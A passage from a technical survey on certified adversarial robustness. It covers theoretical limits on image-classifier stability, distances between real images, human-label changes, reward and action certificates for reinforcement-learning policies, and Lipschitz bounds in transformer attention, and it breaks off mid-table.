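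Certificates and attacks can also be compared across different classifiers. At a radius of 0.5 on CIFAR-10, the best certified accuracy in the smoothing results is 62.8%, and the best accuracy under attack in the collection is 77.1%. At a radius of 3.0 on ImageNet, Hedayatnia and colleagues certified 29 of 100 images, while the best network in the collection kept 31.3% under attack. The ImageNet gap would be wider if the attacked networks had been trained for ℓ2 distances. Still, a smoothed classifier can be proven about as stable at this radius as some strong adversarially trained networks appear to be.

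### A limit for every classifier

An attack tests only one network, so another network might be more robust. Dai and Gifford (2021), in *Image classifiers can not be made robust to small perturbations*, prove a limit that applies to every possible classifier. Let *w* be the width and height of an image in pixels (*n* in the paper). In any class that fills no more than half of the space of all images, an ℓ2 change of order √*w* is enough to move all but a tiny fraction of the images out of the class. At most one class can fill more than half of the space. The later version of the paper, *Fundamental limits on the robustness of image classifiers*, states the condition on class size in this form.

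The proof uses isoperimetry, the study of how much boundary a region of a given volume must have. In a space with many dimensions, a region that fills at most half the space has most of its volume close to its boundary. Dai and Gifford turn this into an argument about counting:

1. Connect two images whenever they differ in exactly one colour value. The number of steps between two images is then the number of values in which they differ.
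2. Take the images in a class that cannot leave it within *k* steps, and call them the core.
3. Add every image within *k* steps of the core. All of these still belong to the class, by the definition of the core.
4. An isoperimetric theorem for this network of images shows that the enlarged set is many times larger than the core. Since it has to fit inside the class, the core can only be a small part of the class.

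A 224×224 colour image has 150,528 values. For *k* ≈ 633, the enlarged set is at least 100 times the size of the core, so changing 633 values, or 0.4% of them, is enough to reclassify over 99% of the images in the class. Each value changes by at most 1, so the ℓ2 distance is at most √633 ≈ 25. In general, for any *c* > 0, the share of a class that withstands every change of size

$$\sqrt{2+c\sqrt{3}\,w}$$

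is less than 2e<sup>−2*c*²</sup>.

This bound grows with the size of the image, but a second theorem gives a smaller distance for images with many brightness levels. With *b* bits per colour value, the share that withstands every change of size

$$c+\frac{2\sqrt{3}\,w}{2^{b}}$$

is less than 2e<sup>−*c*²/2</sup>. The second term covers the rounding between continuous images and the available levels, and it disappears as *b* grows. The table gives the distances that are enough to reclassify over 99% of a class.

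| | 32×32 colour image | 224×224 colour image |
|---|---|---|
| General bound | 9.6 | 25.2 |
| Bound for 256 levels (8 bits) | 3.7 | 6.3 |
| Bound for continuous values | 3.3 | 3.3 |

The continuous bound is the same for every image size, although the diameter of the space grows from 55 to 388.

An intermediate step in the proof says more about small classes. If a class fills a share *v* of the continuous image space, the images in it that are at least *r* from every other class fill at most

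$$\Phi\left(\Phi^{-1}(v)-r\right)$$

of the space, where Φ is the standard normal distribution function from the smoothing formulas. For a class that fills half the space, this puts at least half of its images within 0.67 of another class. The distance is 0.36 for a class that fills a tenth of the space and 0.20 for one that fills a thousandth.

A simple classifier comes close to these limits. Dai and Gifford describe one that adds up all the colour values in an image and gives one label to dark images and another to bright ones. They use it to prove that the limit on the number of changed values has the right order of magnitude. Because the classifier is linear, an image's stable radius is the difference between its total and the midpoint, divided by the square root of the number of values. For images with independent, uniformly random values, the median radius is about 0.19 at any resolution.

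These distances are for typical images among all possible images, nearly all of which look like static. Photographs are such a small share of these images that a classifier could have a large stable radius at every photograph without violating the theorem. The same applies to human vision. Dai and Gifford imagine a person who labels pictures on a screen and leaves static unlabelled. For most of the pictures the person would label, there must then be a small change that would make them leave the picture unlabelled, but "most" again refers to all possible pictures.

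An upper limit on the stable radius for photographs requires an assumption about how photographs are distributed. *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier* (Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi, 2018) assumes that a smooth function generates them from a long list of random numbers. A small change in those numbers can then move an image into another class, and because the function is smooth, the image changes little. The resulting limit depends on the function. The paper also considers that real photographs may not fit this model, because if people's classifications of natural images are stable under small changes, smooth functions of many random numbers cannot describe those images well.

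### A limit on learning from data

A stable and accurate classifier may exist and still be impossible to learn from the available examples. Prach and Lampert (2024), in *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification*, prove this for a family of artificial problems with two labels. For any number *m* of training examples, there is a family in which

- every problem has a classifier with 100% robust accuracy,
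- one simple learning algorithm finds a classifier with 100% ordinary accuracy on every problem, and
- every learning algorithm gets a robust accuracy below 51% on average over the family, when a coin flip would give 50%.

The inputs are lists of *n* numbers, where *n* is log<sub>2</sub> *m* rounded up, plus 7. Every number except the last is 1 or −1, chosen at random, so together these numbers specify a corner of a cube. A hidden rule assigns a label to each corner, and the family contains every possible rule. The last number is tiny but has the same sign as the correct label.

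An ordinary classifier can classify an input by the sign of its last number. An adversary can set that number to 0 with a tiny change, so a robust classifier has to use the hidden rule instead. A classifier that had the rule could round the other numbers back to 1 or −1 and would withstand any change smaller than 1. But the training examples show the rule's output only at the corners they include, and a learner can only guess at the others.

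With 50,000 examples, the size of CIFAR-10's training set, *n* is 23 and the cube has about 4.2 million corners. The examples cover at most 1.2% of them, so robust accuracy cannot exceed about 50.6% on average. More computing power would not help, because the data do not contain the missing information. Plaut and colleagues' example of an unlearnable mentor also uses a separate coin flip for each part of the input space.

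Prach and Lampert also prove that if some classifier withstands all ℓ∞ changes up to δ and every input value lies between 0 and 1, then 37·⌈1/δ⌉<sup>*n*</sup> examples, a number exponential in *n*, are enough for 99% average robust accuracy at δ/2. The learner only has to copy the label of the nearest training example. For CIFAR-10's 3,072 dimensions and δ = ½, this comes to about 10<sup>926</sup> examples. Classifying real images involves far more structure than learning arbitrary rules on a cube, so neither theorem can be used to predict how much data image classifiers need.

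### Signs of the same problem in CIFAR-10

Prach and Lampert tested whether CIFAR-10 also contains small features that help ordinary classifiers but are useless to robust ones. They trained networks on only selected principal components of the images, which are directions in the input space ordered by how much the images vary along them.

| Components kept (of 3,072) | Share of variance | Test accuracy, ordinary network |
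|---|---|---|
| First 16 | 72% | 43% |
| All but the first 512 | 2% | 85% |
| Last 1,024 | 0.02% | 39% |

Most of the information an ordinary network needs lies in directions where images hardly differ, so small changes can erase it. Prach and Lampert then combined the first 16 components with all those after the 512th. An ordinary network reached 86% test accuracy on these images, but a Lipschitz-bounded network's certified accuracy was only 35% at a radius of 0.141. These images resemble the cube in that their large features generalize poorly and an adversary can overwrite their small ones.

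They also examined whether Lipschitz-bounded networks are simply too limited. A network without convolutions, trained for 3,000 passes on unaltered images, had almost perfect certified accuracy on those images even at a radius of 1.0, but did much worse on test images. They also built a single architecture that could reach either 93.2% ordinary accuracy or 61.7% certified accuracy, depending on the loss, but not both at once.

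Because the near-perfect training result rests on certificates, it proves that a classifier can be correct and stable to a distance of 1.0 around nearly all of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images. At that distance, the obstacle on this data set is generalization to new images, not the geometry of the image space.

More data reduces this obstacle. Prach and Lampert kept total computation constant and found a steady gain in certified accuracy from doubling CIFAR-10's training set. They found the same pattern on CIFAR-100 and on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, except where accuracy was already near its floor or ceiling. More computation with the same data helped much less. Because they measured certified accuracy, some of the difficulty they found may come from loose certificates, and the experiments cannot establish how much data would be enough.

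### Where the stable radius must lie

Together, the certificates and attacks bound the median stable radius on test images, counting misclassified images as having radius zero. The median is at least any radius at which a method certifies more than half of the images, and at most any radius at which an attack leaves fewer than half correctly classified.

| Data and classifier | Median at least | Median at most |
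|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ordinary ResNet-18 | – | 0.5 |
| CIFAR-10, Lipschitz-bounded ResNet-18 with K = 1 | 0.14 | 0.5 |
| CIFAR-10, largest LipNeXt | 0.42 | – |
| CIFAR-10, best smoothed classifier at 0.5 | 0.5 | – |
| ImageNet, ten adversarially trained networks | – | 3.0 |
| ImageNet, best smoothed classifier at 1.0 | 1.0 | – |

Only the network with K = 1 has both limits, which differ by a factor of about 3.5. The table omits the best adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network because it has no certificate and still classified 77.1% of images correctly under attacks of radius 0.5. Its median attack distance is therefore above 0.5, but its median stable radius could be smaller if the attacks missed closer adversarial examples.

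All the upper limits in the table are below 1% of the diameter of the input space, but the table has none for the most stable classifiers, LipNeXt and the smoothed classifiers. Dai and Gifford's theorem does not give one for photographs either. For these classifiers, the only upper limit left is the distance to the nearest real image that the classifier puts in a different class.

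## How far apart real images lie, and where the right answer changes

A stable neighbourhood helps an agent copy a decision only if other real inputs fall inside it and the right answer is the same for all of them. Both conditions depend on the data and the task, whatever network the agent uses. Researchers have measured how far apart images of different classes lie and how much an image can change before people label it differently.

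### Distances between images of different classes

Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, searched each of four data sets for the closest pair of images with different labels, measured by ℓ∞ distance. They compared the training images with one another, then each test image with the training set. They call data *r*-separated if images of different classes are always at least 2*r* apart, so that balls of radius *r* around them do not overlap. The last column gives *r*, half the smallest distance found.

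| Data set | Usual attack radius | Closest training pair | Closest test–training pair | *r* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 0.1 | 0.737 | 0.812 | 0.37 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.212 | 0.220 | 0.11 |
| SVHN (photographed house numbers) | 0.031 | 0.094 | 0.110 | 0.047 |
| Restricted ImageNet (a subset of classes) | 0.005 | 0.180 | 0.224 | 0.09 |

In every data set *r* is larger than the attack radius researchers usually test, by a factor of 1.5 for SVHN and 18 for Restricted ImageNet. These figures leave out one pair of duplicate images with different labels and one very noisy image from SVHN, and three such pairs and two noisy images from Restricted ImageNet. *OCCAM* (2024) reports a similar check that found no conflicting labels in CIFAR-10 and eight cases among 40,000 ImageNet images. No classifier can get both copies right when their labels differ, but such cases are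 too rare to affect accuracy much.

Risse, Göpfert and Göpfert (2020), in *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective*, made the same kind of measurement in ℓ2 distance, after removing duplicates and corrupted images:

| Data set | Images compared | Closest pair of different classes (ℓ2) | Half that distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 10,000 | 3.03 | 1.52 |
| CIFAR-10 | 10,000 | 3.61 | 1.80 |
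| Tiny ImageNet (64×64 pixels) | 98,139 | 5.24 | 2.62 |
| German traffic signs (32×32 pixels) | 10,000 | 0.90 | 0.45 |

The distance between the closest CIFAR-10 pair is 26 times the customary radius of 0.141 and 3.6 times a radius of 1.0. A larger sample would probably contain closer pairs, but Prach and Lampert certified nearly all the training images at a radius of 1.0, and any two of those certified images with different labels must be more than 2.0 apart. Otherwise their neighbourhoods would share a point to which the network would have to give two labels.

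Correct labelling limits the certified radius more for traffic signs, because two signs with different meanings are only 0.90 apart. A network with a certified radius of 1.0 at both would have to give them the same label and be wrong about one. A radius of 0.141 doesn't cause this conflict.

For full-size ImageNet pictures, the ℓ∞ figures give only a weak lower bound on ℓ2 distance, because the ℓ2 distance between two images is never smaller than their ℓ∞ distance. Restricted ImageNet's classes are at least 0.18 apart in ℓ2, which is more than 0.141 but does not rule out images of different classes within 1.0 of each other. The true distance is probably much larger, since enlarging a picture from 64×64 to 224×224 pixels multiplies ℓ2 distances by about 3.5, which would turn Tiny ImageNet's 5.24 into roughly 18.

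### What the separation makes possible

Yang and colleagues prove that *r*-separated data always permit a classifier that is accurate and stable out to *r*. For each class *i*, the classifier computes the score

$$f_i(x) \;=\; \frac{1}{r}\,\times\,\text{distance from } x \text{ to the nearest member of class } i$$

and chooses the class with the lowest score. A member of a class has a score of 0 for its own class and at least 2 for every other, because the other classes are at least 2*r* away. Moving the input by a distance *s* changes each distance by at most *s*, so each score has a Lipschitz constant of 1/*r*. A move shorter than *r* therefore raises the correct score to less than 1 and leaves every other score above 1.

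The proof works for any measure of distance. If all CIFAR-10 images of different classes were at least 3.61 apart in ℓ2, *r* would be 1.80 and the Lipschitz constant about 0.55. Like K, this constant is informative only together with the margin, which is at least 2 here.

The members of class *i* here are all the images that could occur in the class, so nobody can build this classifier from a finite data set. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they measured samples, not whole distributions. They conclude that accuracy and stability do not conflict on these data sets, and they attribute the loss of accuracy in practice to the training methods. The robust networks they trained did much better on training images than on test images, which is consistent with Prach and Lampert's finding that generalization is the obstacle on CIFAR-10.

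### How sparsely real images fill the space

Risse and colleagues compared only images of different classes, so another image of the same class could still lie within a certified radius. How often this happens depends on the intrinsic dimension of the data, the number of independent ways real images vary. If the intrinsic dimension is 10, halving the radius around an image cuts the expected number of neighbours by a factor of about a thousand (2<sup>10</sup>).

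Pope, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *The Intrinsic Dimension of Images and Its Impact on Learning*, use this relation in reverse. They measure the distances T<sub>1</sub>, T<sub>2</sub>, …, T<sub>*k*</sub> from an image to its *k* nearest neighbours and compute

$$\text{dimension at } x \;=\; \left[\frac{1}{k-1}\sum_{j=1}^{k-1}\ln\frac{T_k(x)}{T_j(x)}\right]^{-1}$$

When the neighbours all lie at nearly the same distance, the logarithms are small and the estimated dimension is high. Pope and colleagues combine the estimates from many images by averaging their inverses. Depending on *k*, they obtain 7 to 13 dimensions for MNIST, 13 to 26 for CIFAR-10 and 26 to 43 for ImageNet, where each image consists of 150,528 numbers.

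The method assumes that images are spread evenly within small neighbourhoods, which nobody can verify for photographs. As a check, Pope and colleagues generated artificial dog pictures from 10 freely varying numbers, and the method's estimates of their dimension were close to 10. Other methods can disagree widely. *A Survey and Comparative Evaluation of Intrinsic Dimension Estimators* (2025) applied eight of them to images of the handwritten digit 1, for which researchers expect a dimension of 8 to 11. Six gave values between 7.9 and 13, but one gave 85.

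Even the low estimates of the dimension imply that close neighbours are rare. Halving the distance from a typical CIFAR-10 image to its nearest neighbour would take about 8,000 times as many images if the dimension is 13, and 67 million times as many if it is 26. If the nearest neighbour is at a distance of 4, the distance must be halved twice to reach 1.0, so the collection would have to grow by that factor twice before it was likely to contain an image that close.

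These data sets consist of separate photographs, while an agent with a camera receives a continuous stream of similar frames. But camera noise alone can make those frames differ by more than a certified radius. Suppose the noise in each colour value has a standard deviation of one brightness level out of 255. Two pictures of a motionless scene would then differ by about 0.31 at 32×32 pixels, where the customary radius is 0.141, and by about 2.1 at 224×224, where it is 1.0. A classifier would very probably give both pictures the same label, since random noise rarely changes a prediction, but the certificate would not prove it.

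### Small changes that alter the right answer

The distance between images in a data set does not show where the right answer changes, because the data set may contain no images from the region in between. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues explored that region for MNIST in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (2020). They looked for invariance-based adversarial examples, which are images altered so that the correct label changes but the network's label stays the same. An ordinary adversarial example changes only the network's label.

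For each of 100 digits, their algorithm slightly rotated and shifted digits of other classes, found the one closest to the original, and changed the original towards it within a fixed ℓ∞ radius. One of the researchers also altered 50 digits by hand. Forty people then each labelled 100 digits, half of which were unaltered. A change counted as successful if at least 70% of the people agreed on a label that differed from the original.

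| ℓ∞ radius | Successful changes, algorithm | Successful changes, by hand |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 21% | 26% |
| 0.4 | 37% | 88% |

People agreed almost perfectly on the unaltered digits. MNIST is *r*-separated with *r* = 0.37, so Yang and colleagues' classifier would keep its label throughout a ball of radius 0.3 around every digit. The result at 0.3 shows that, by human judgement, this label would be wrong for some images in these balls.

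Tramèr and colleagues also tested a network with a certified accuracy of 87% at a radius of 0.4. The network gave the original label to 96% of the algorithm's 100 examples at that radius, but agreed with the human labels on only 63%. It agreed with people on 12% of the digits altered by hand, about the rate expected from guessing. The certificates were valid, but the correct label had changed inside the certified region.

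A radius of 0.4 lets every pixel change by up to 102 brightness levels, far more than the usual radii for colour images. Tramèr and colleagues chose MNIST because it was the only image data set on which networks withstood such large changes. Their ImageNet examples are further away. Replacing a goldfinch with a pineapple moved the picture by 19 in ℓ2 distance, and replacing a hermit crab with a strawberry moved it by 22. Replacing a smaller object would change the picture less.

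*A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (Borji, 2026), a pilot study, gives a rough idea of how far a CIFAR-10 image can be altered before people stop recognizing it. Borji altered photographs by a chosen ℓ2 distance so that a network still gave the correct label with nearly full confidence. Five people then labelled the altered photographs or answered "cannot tell".

| ℓ2 distance | 0 | 1 | 2.5 | 5 | 8 | 16 |
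|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People correct | 85% | 88% | 88% | 63% | 37% | 8% |
| "Cannot tell" | 7% | 6% | 0% | 11% | 37% | 83% |

The percentages for the altered images are very uncertain, because there were only 12 to 19 judgements at each distance. They suggest that people still give the original label to images changed in this way well beyond a radius of 1.0. At the largest distance people mostly saw no recognizable object, so the changes had removed the right answer rather than replaced it with another class. Borji chose the changes to preserve the network's label, not to mislead people, so changes chosen to mislead people might alter their labels at a shorter distance.

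### Why more invariance can mean more error

Suppose the nearest picture with a different correct label is at distance *e* from a given picture. A classifier that labels the given picture correctly and keeps the same label beyond distance *e* must mislabel that nearest picture. A classifier with a stable radius below *e* can avoid this error, but it may change its label after a larger, meaningless change, such as noise spread over the whole picture. If some meaningless changes are larger than some meaningful ones, no single radius prevents both errors.

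Tramèr and colleagues show that finding a better measure of distance is as hard as the original classification task. If a measure placed every picture closer to all pictures with the same correct label than to any picture with a different one, one labelled example per class would be enough to classify every picture by its nearest example. Plaut and colleagues' X-ray encoding has a similar difficulty.

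In the MNIST experiments, more robust networks made more errors of this kind. An ordinary network agreed with the human label on 33% of the algorithm's successful examples at 0.3, while a network trained to withstand attacks of that size agreed on none. These percentages come from only about 20 images, but Tramèr and colleagues found the same trend across networks trained for a range of radii. Even networks trained to withstand changes smaller than 0.1 did worse than an ordinary one.

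Normal test accuracy does not reveal this problem. MNIST digits are centred and straightened, so some crude features are more reliable on them than on handwriting in general. The number of bright pixels, for example, helps to identify an 8 even after large changes to the image. A network that relies on such a feature can have high certified accuracy on the test set, although people do not recognize an 8 by counting bright pixels. Training on rotated and shifted digits improved agreement with people, but the networks trained for large radii still agreed with people less than an ordinary network did.

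### A traffic light in pixel distance

A pure red pixel has colour values (1, 0, 0) and a pure green one (0, 1, 0). If a traffic light fills a single pixel, switching it from red to green changes two values by 1 each and moves the image by √2 ≈ 1.41. If it fills a 3×3 patch, 18 values change and the distance is √18 ≈ 4.24. A ball of radius 1 around the red-light image therefore excludes even the one-pixel change.

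If a network labels the pictures with the red and the green light correctly, their stable neighbourhoods cannot overlap, so the two radii can add up to at most 1.41. A network with a certified radius of 1.0 at both pictures would have to give them the same label. A distant light in haze is less vivid than a pure colour, so red and green are closer together. If the red value falls by only 0.5 and the green value rises by 0.5, the image moves by 0.71, which is within a radius of 1.

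Changes that don't affect the right answer can move a picture much farther. Brightening every colour value of a 224×224 picture by three levels out of 255 moves it by 4.6, more than switching the 3×3 light does, and a person would hardly notice. Two pictures can therefore be close in pixel distance but differ greatly in danger, or be farther apart and equally dangerous. If an agent measured similarity by pixel distance and driving through the red light were certain to cause a catastrophe, the constant L in local generalization would have to be at least 1/1.41 ≈ 0.71 for the pure one-pixel light, and at least 1.41 for the hazy one.

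*Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality* (Muthukumar, Pal and colleagues, 2025) proposes a measure that takes the direction of a change into account. For each picture, the method takes the straight lines to a selection of training images from other classes and calculates how far the change moves the picture along each line, as a fraction of the line's length. The measure is the largest of these fractions, scaled so that going halfway counts as 1.

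They tested the new measure on ImageNet with 30 kinds of corruption, such as noise, blur and fog, at five strengths each. A threshold on this measure could allow most of these corruptions and still exclude changes that turned a picture into one from another class. No ℓ∞ threshold could do both, because many harmless corruptions were as large in ℓ∞ distance as the changes that altered the class.

Muthukumar and colleagues did not ask people to label the altered pictures, and their harmful changes replaced the whole image. Their measure would probably miss the change to the traffic light. A change of length 1.41 moves an image at most 1.41 in any direction, so if the nearest training image of another class were 40 away, the measure could not exceed 0.07. It would detect the danger only if the training set contained a nearly identical scene with the other light.

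### What a certificate leaves unsettled about security

Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that certified robustness does not yet make a system secure. A deployed system has no correct label to check its prediction against. An adversarial example can also have a certificate, and its certified radius may be the distance to an input that the network classifies correctly. A certificate therefore does not show whether someone has tampered with the input.

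The objection is weaker if the size of the attack is known. Suppose an attacker can move an input by at most 0.1 and the altered input has a certified radius of 0.141. The original then lies inside the certified ball, so the attack has not changed the prediction. Cullen and colleagues accept this reasoning but point out that the prediction may already have been wrong for the original input. Rotating or shifting a picture can also move it far beyond any certified radius without making it look suspicious.

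They add that a radius of 2 has no clear meaning on its own, because all of a data set's inputs may lie within that distance of one another, or none may. At the measured distances, balls of radius 2 around the two closest CIFAR-10 images of different classes would overlap slightly, and balls of the same radius around the two closest traffic signs of different classes would each contain the other sign. A third concern is that an attacker who can see the certificates learns where not to look for adversarial examples, so Cullen and colleagues recommend showing certificates only to trusted users.

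Cullen and colleagues answer two objections in their position paper, which seems to have drawn no published reply so far. The first is that a partial improvement in security is still an improvement. They agree, but fear that the word "guarantee" will lead users to neglect other protections. The second is that certificates are still research tools for specialists who know their limits. Cullen and colleagues respond that non-specialists will eventually rely on the results, so researchers should explain now which changes a certificate covers.

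## Certified radii of policies and language models

Certificates developed for images also apply to policies with finitely many actions, but policies are harder to certify than image classifiers because each action influences what the agent observes next. Researchers in reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from rewards, have therefore developed two kinds of guarantee. An action certificate proves that the agent's choice in one state stays the same if its observation changes by less than some distance. A reward certificate proves a lower bound on the total reward over an episode, even if some actions change.

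### Certificates for a single action

Wu and colleagues certify single actions by smoothing their networks' estimates of long-run reward. At every step they add Gaussian noise to 10,000 copies of the observation and compute the estimates for each copy. These estimates can have any size, so the method clips them to a fixed range before averaging them for each action. The smoothed policy takes the action with the highest average. To certify that action, they rescale the two highest averages to lie between 0 and 1 and substitute them for *p* and *p*₂ in the longer smoothing formula. The certificates apply to the smoothed policy.

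The radii depend heavily on the game. In Freeway, where the agent has to cross a busy road, three training methods designed to resist small perturbations kept their normal scores with noise as high as σ = 4. RadialRL, which trains on a bound on the worst-case loss, reached its largest certified radius, 1.6, at σ = 1. Two versions of SA-MDP, which penalizes changes of action, exceeded 2.0 at σ = 4. Ordinary training worked best with σ around 0.1, and its radii stayed small even with more noise. Wu and colleagues describe the observations as colour images of 210×160 pixels, so a radius of 1.6 is about 0.5% of the diameter of the input space.

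Agents playing Pong, a simple table-tennis game, tolerate much less noise. Wu and colleagues recommend σ between 0.01 and 0.03 for almost all training methods. With 10,000 samples and their confidence level, the formula cannot give a radius above 2.25σ, so the certified radius at these noise levels cannot exceed about 0.07.

The radius in Pong also changes during play. It is small while the ball flies towards the opponent and large while it approaches the agent's own paddle. When the choice of action matters little, the actions' averages are nearly tied, so a tiny change in the input can reverse their order, but this barely affects the game. A small radius therefore doesn't necessarily indicate danger. Local generalization allows for this because it only restricts switches between actions that differ in safety.

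Each of these radii has up to a 5% chance of being invalid, compared with the usual 0.1% for images. Wu and colleagues give the joint confidence for N attacked states as 0.95<sup>N</sup> and expect N to be small in practice. But their guarantee allows a perturbation at every step, and over 200 steps the joint confidence falls to about 0.00004. Lowering the failure probability to one in a million per state would make the radii only somewhat smaller, because it would raise the allowance for sampling error from 1.2% to 2.6% of the range of the estimates. Speed is a bigger obstacle, since the 10,000 network evaluations for a single action took 2 to 9 seconds.

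### How one changed action affects an episode

Suppose in a run of 200 steps, every action has a certified radius above 0.1 except the one at step 50. An adversary who can change each observation by 0.1 may be able to change that action. If it changes, the agent enters states that were not in the original run, and the certificates for steps 51 to 200 no longer apply. The certificates guarantee that all the actions stay the same only if the smallest radius in the run exceeds the size of the perturbation. In a deterministic environment, the total reward then stays the same too.

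If some actions can change, the certifier has to examine where they lead. Wu and colleagues do this with a search tree:

1. In the initial state, they compute a radius for each alternative action, below which the certificate rules it out.
2. For a given size of perturbation, they follow every action that they cannot rule out, and repeat the procedure in each state they reach.
3. The lowest total reward among all these runs is the guaranteed minimum for that size.
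4. They increase the size to the next radius at which another action becomes possible, and extend the tree.

If two actions are possible at each of 20 steps, the tree already has about a million branches. The searches took between a few hours and five days. They also need a deterministic simulator that can return to earlier states, and the result applies to only one initial state. The table gives some of the guaranteed scores for 200 steps of Freeway.

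| Training method | Perturbation at every step | σ | Guaranteed points |
|---|---|---|---|
| SA-MDP | 0.001 | 0.005 | 3 |
| RadialRL | 1.2 | 0.75 | 2 |
| RadialRL | 1.2 | 1.0 | 1 |
| RadialRL | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1 |
| RadialRL | 1.5 | 4.0 | 0 |

More noise does not always help. It makes the averages change more slowly, but it also brings the averages for different actions closer together.

### Certificates for total reward

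Kumar, Levine and Feizi (2021), in *Policy Smoothing for Provably Robust Reinforcement Learning*, avoid the search by treating a whole episode as one noisy input. At each step the agent adds noise to its observation once and acts on the result, so smoothing costs almost no extra computation. The adversary changes the observation at step *t* by *v*<sub>t</sub> and has a single budget B for the episode:

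$$\sqrt{\lVert v_1\rVert_2^2+\lVert v_2\rVert_2^2+\dots+\lVert v_T\rVert_2^2}\;\le\;B$$

The adversary can spend this budget on a few decisive moments, such as the ball's approach to the paddle in Pong. Let *p* be the probability that the smoothed agent achieves some outcome when nobody interferes. Kumar and colleagues prove that under any attack within the budget,

$$\text{probability of the same outcome} \;\ge\; \Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(p)-\frac{B}{\sigma}\right)$$

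The bound has the same form as the one for a single image, but it needs a new proof. During an episode, the agent's actions can reveal something about the noise it has added so far, and an adversary can use this to choose the next perturbation. The distribution of noisy observations under attack is then no longer a shifted copy of the original distribution. Kumar and colleagues show that such an adversary cannot lower the probability below the bound, which describes an adversary who uses the entire perturbation budget on the first observation. They also construct a one-step game that attains the bound, so no better bound can hold for every game.

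The outcome can be any yes-or-no event, such as finishing an episode without a catastrophe. If none of 10,000 noisy practice episodes ends in catastrophe, the chance of survival under that noise is at least 99.97%, with 95% confidence. This lower bound falls to 99.2% against an adversary with a budget of σ, and to 92.4% with a budget of 2σ.

Kumar and colleagues tested four tasks:

- one round of Pong, which lasts about 100 steps,
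- 250 steps of Freeway,
- CartPole, in which the agent balances a pole on a moving cart,
- Mountain Car, in which the agent controls a car's acceleration to reach a destination.

Mountain Car has continuous actions, so an action certificate would not apply to it. In Pong and CartPole, the minimum average reward guaranteed for the smoothed agent was higher than the reward an unprotected agent earned under attack. The smoothed agents did much better under attack than their guaranteed minimums, but Kumar and colleagues could not tell whether the certificate was loose or their attack was weak.

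The method failed for a full game of Pong, which continues until one player has scored 21 points. The bound allows for the worst case, a game in which one early change affects all later rewards. In Pong, losing one round hardly affects the next, so an adversary has to attack each round separately. Attacking 25 rounds takes about five times the budget of one round, because the budget grows with the square root of the number of rounds. The agent cannot tolerate five times as much noise, so B/σ becomes too large for a useful guarantee.

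Agents that run for a long time have the same problem. An ℓ2 budget of 2 spread evenly over a million steps allows a change of only 0.002 per step. Wu and colleagues' perturbations of 1.2 at each of 200 steps have a combined ℓ2 length of 17, about 23 times σ = 0.75. Kumar and colleagues' bound would guarantee almost nothing at that ratio. The search tree can still guarantee two points because it follows the actual game instead of assuming the worst possible one.

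A reward certificate also covers fewer situations than an action certificate. An action certificate holds for every observation within the radius, whether someone has tampered with it or the agent really is in a different situation. A reward certificate assumes that the environment is the same as in the practice episodes and that only the observations are wrong. The agents in Plaut and colleagues' theorems have no practice episodes, so nobody could estimate *p* for them in this way.

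### Later certificates for policies

*Reward Certification for Policy Smoothed Reinforcement Learning* (2023) bounds the average reward, computing its minimum directly by optimization rather than deriving it from the probability of each reward level. A policy with a high average reward can still fail disastrously in rare episodes. *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations* (2026) bounds an exponential utility instead, which can give bad episodes extra weight.

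Other researchers train networks so that more robustness can be certified. *CAMP in the Odyssey* (2025) splits a radius for the whole run into radii for the individual steps and trains the network to enlarge them. *Robust Behavior Cloning Via Global Lipschitz Regularization* (2025) limits the Lipschitz constant of a policy that learns by imitating recorded decisions. Its theorem relates this constant to the reward that an adversary can take away. This resembles the mentor model, but the theorem also assumes that the environment's rewards and transitions are smooth. *On Robust Reinforcement Learning with Lipschitz-Bounded Policy Networks* (2024) compared Lipschitz-bounded policies on Pong and a swinging pendulum, but measured robustness only by experiment.

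Smoothing a policy can also make it much worse at its task. *Robust Multi-Agent Path Finding under Observation Attacks* (2026) studies agents that must reach their destinations without getting in each other's way. The largest average certified radius for an action was 0.207, but smoothing with σ = 0.10 reduced every policy's success rate to about 65% even without an attack. The researchers therefore recommend deploying the unsmoothed policy, to which the certificate does not apply, and use the radius only as a rough check that training has produced a smooth policy.

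### Why attention has no global Lipschitz constant

Most language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and represents each token by a list of numbers called an embedding. Its attention layers replace each token's list with a weighted average of information from all the tokens. The weights are computed from dot products between pairs of lists, so they depend on the input, whereas the weights in an ordinary linear layer are fixed after training.

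A small example shows why this matters. Suppose there are three tokens, each represented by a single number, with the values 0, *c* and −*c*, and all the layer's learned weights equal 1. The first token gives equal weight to all three, so its output is 0. If its value rises from 0 to a small number *t*, the weights shift towards *c* and the output becomes approximately

$$\left(\frac{1}{3}+\frac{2c^2}{3}\right)t$$

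The output moves 67 times as far as the input for *c* = 10, and 6,667 times as far for *c* = 100. Since *c* can be arbitrarily large, no finite Lipschitz constant holds for every input. *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention* (2020) proves this for standard dot-product attention in general by showing that the layer's slope can grow with the variance of the other tokens.

The Lipschitz constant is finite if the inputs are bounded. *Memory Limitations of Prompt Tuning in Transformers* (2025) argues that they always are in practice, because a transformer has only finitely many possible inputs. The resulting bounds may still be too large to be useful. According to *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026), a review of the field, they grow with the length of the sequence and the size of the inputs, so a long text gets a weaker guarantee than a short one.

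One transformer design replaces the dot product in attention with a negative squared distance. This gives the attention layer a finite Lipschitz constant, but the constant grows with sequence length. LipsFormer replaces every component of a transformer with a Lipschitz-continuous substitute. Brau and colleagues know of no transformer with certified radii comparable to those of convolutional networks, and consider these designs more useful for stabilizing training than for certification.

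### Transformers with enforced bounds

*Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds* (2025) tests how accurate a language model can be on held-out text when its Lipschitz constant stays below a chosen limit throughout training. The method constrains the weights and uses the Muon optimizer, whose updates have a fixed spectral norm.

| Model | Upper bound on the Lipschitz constant | Accuracy |
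|---|---|---|
| Trained on Shakespeare | below 2 | 60% |
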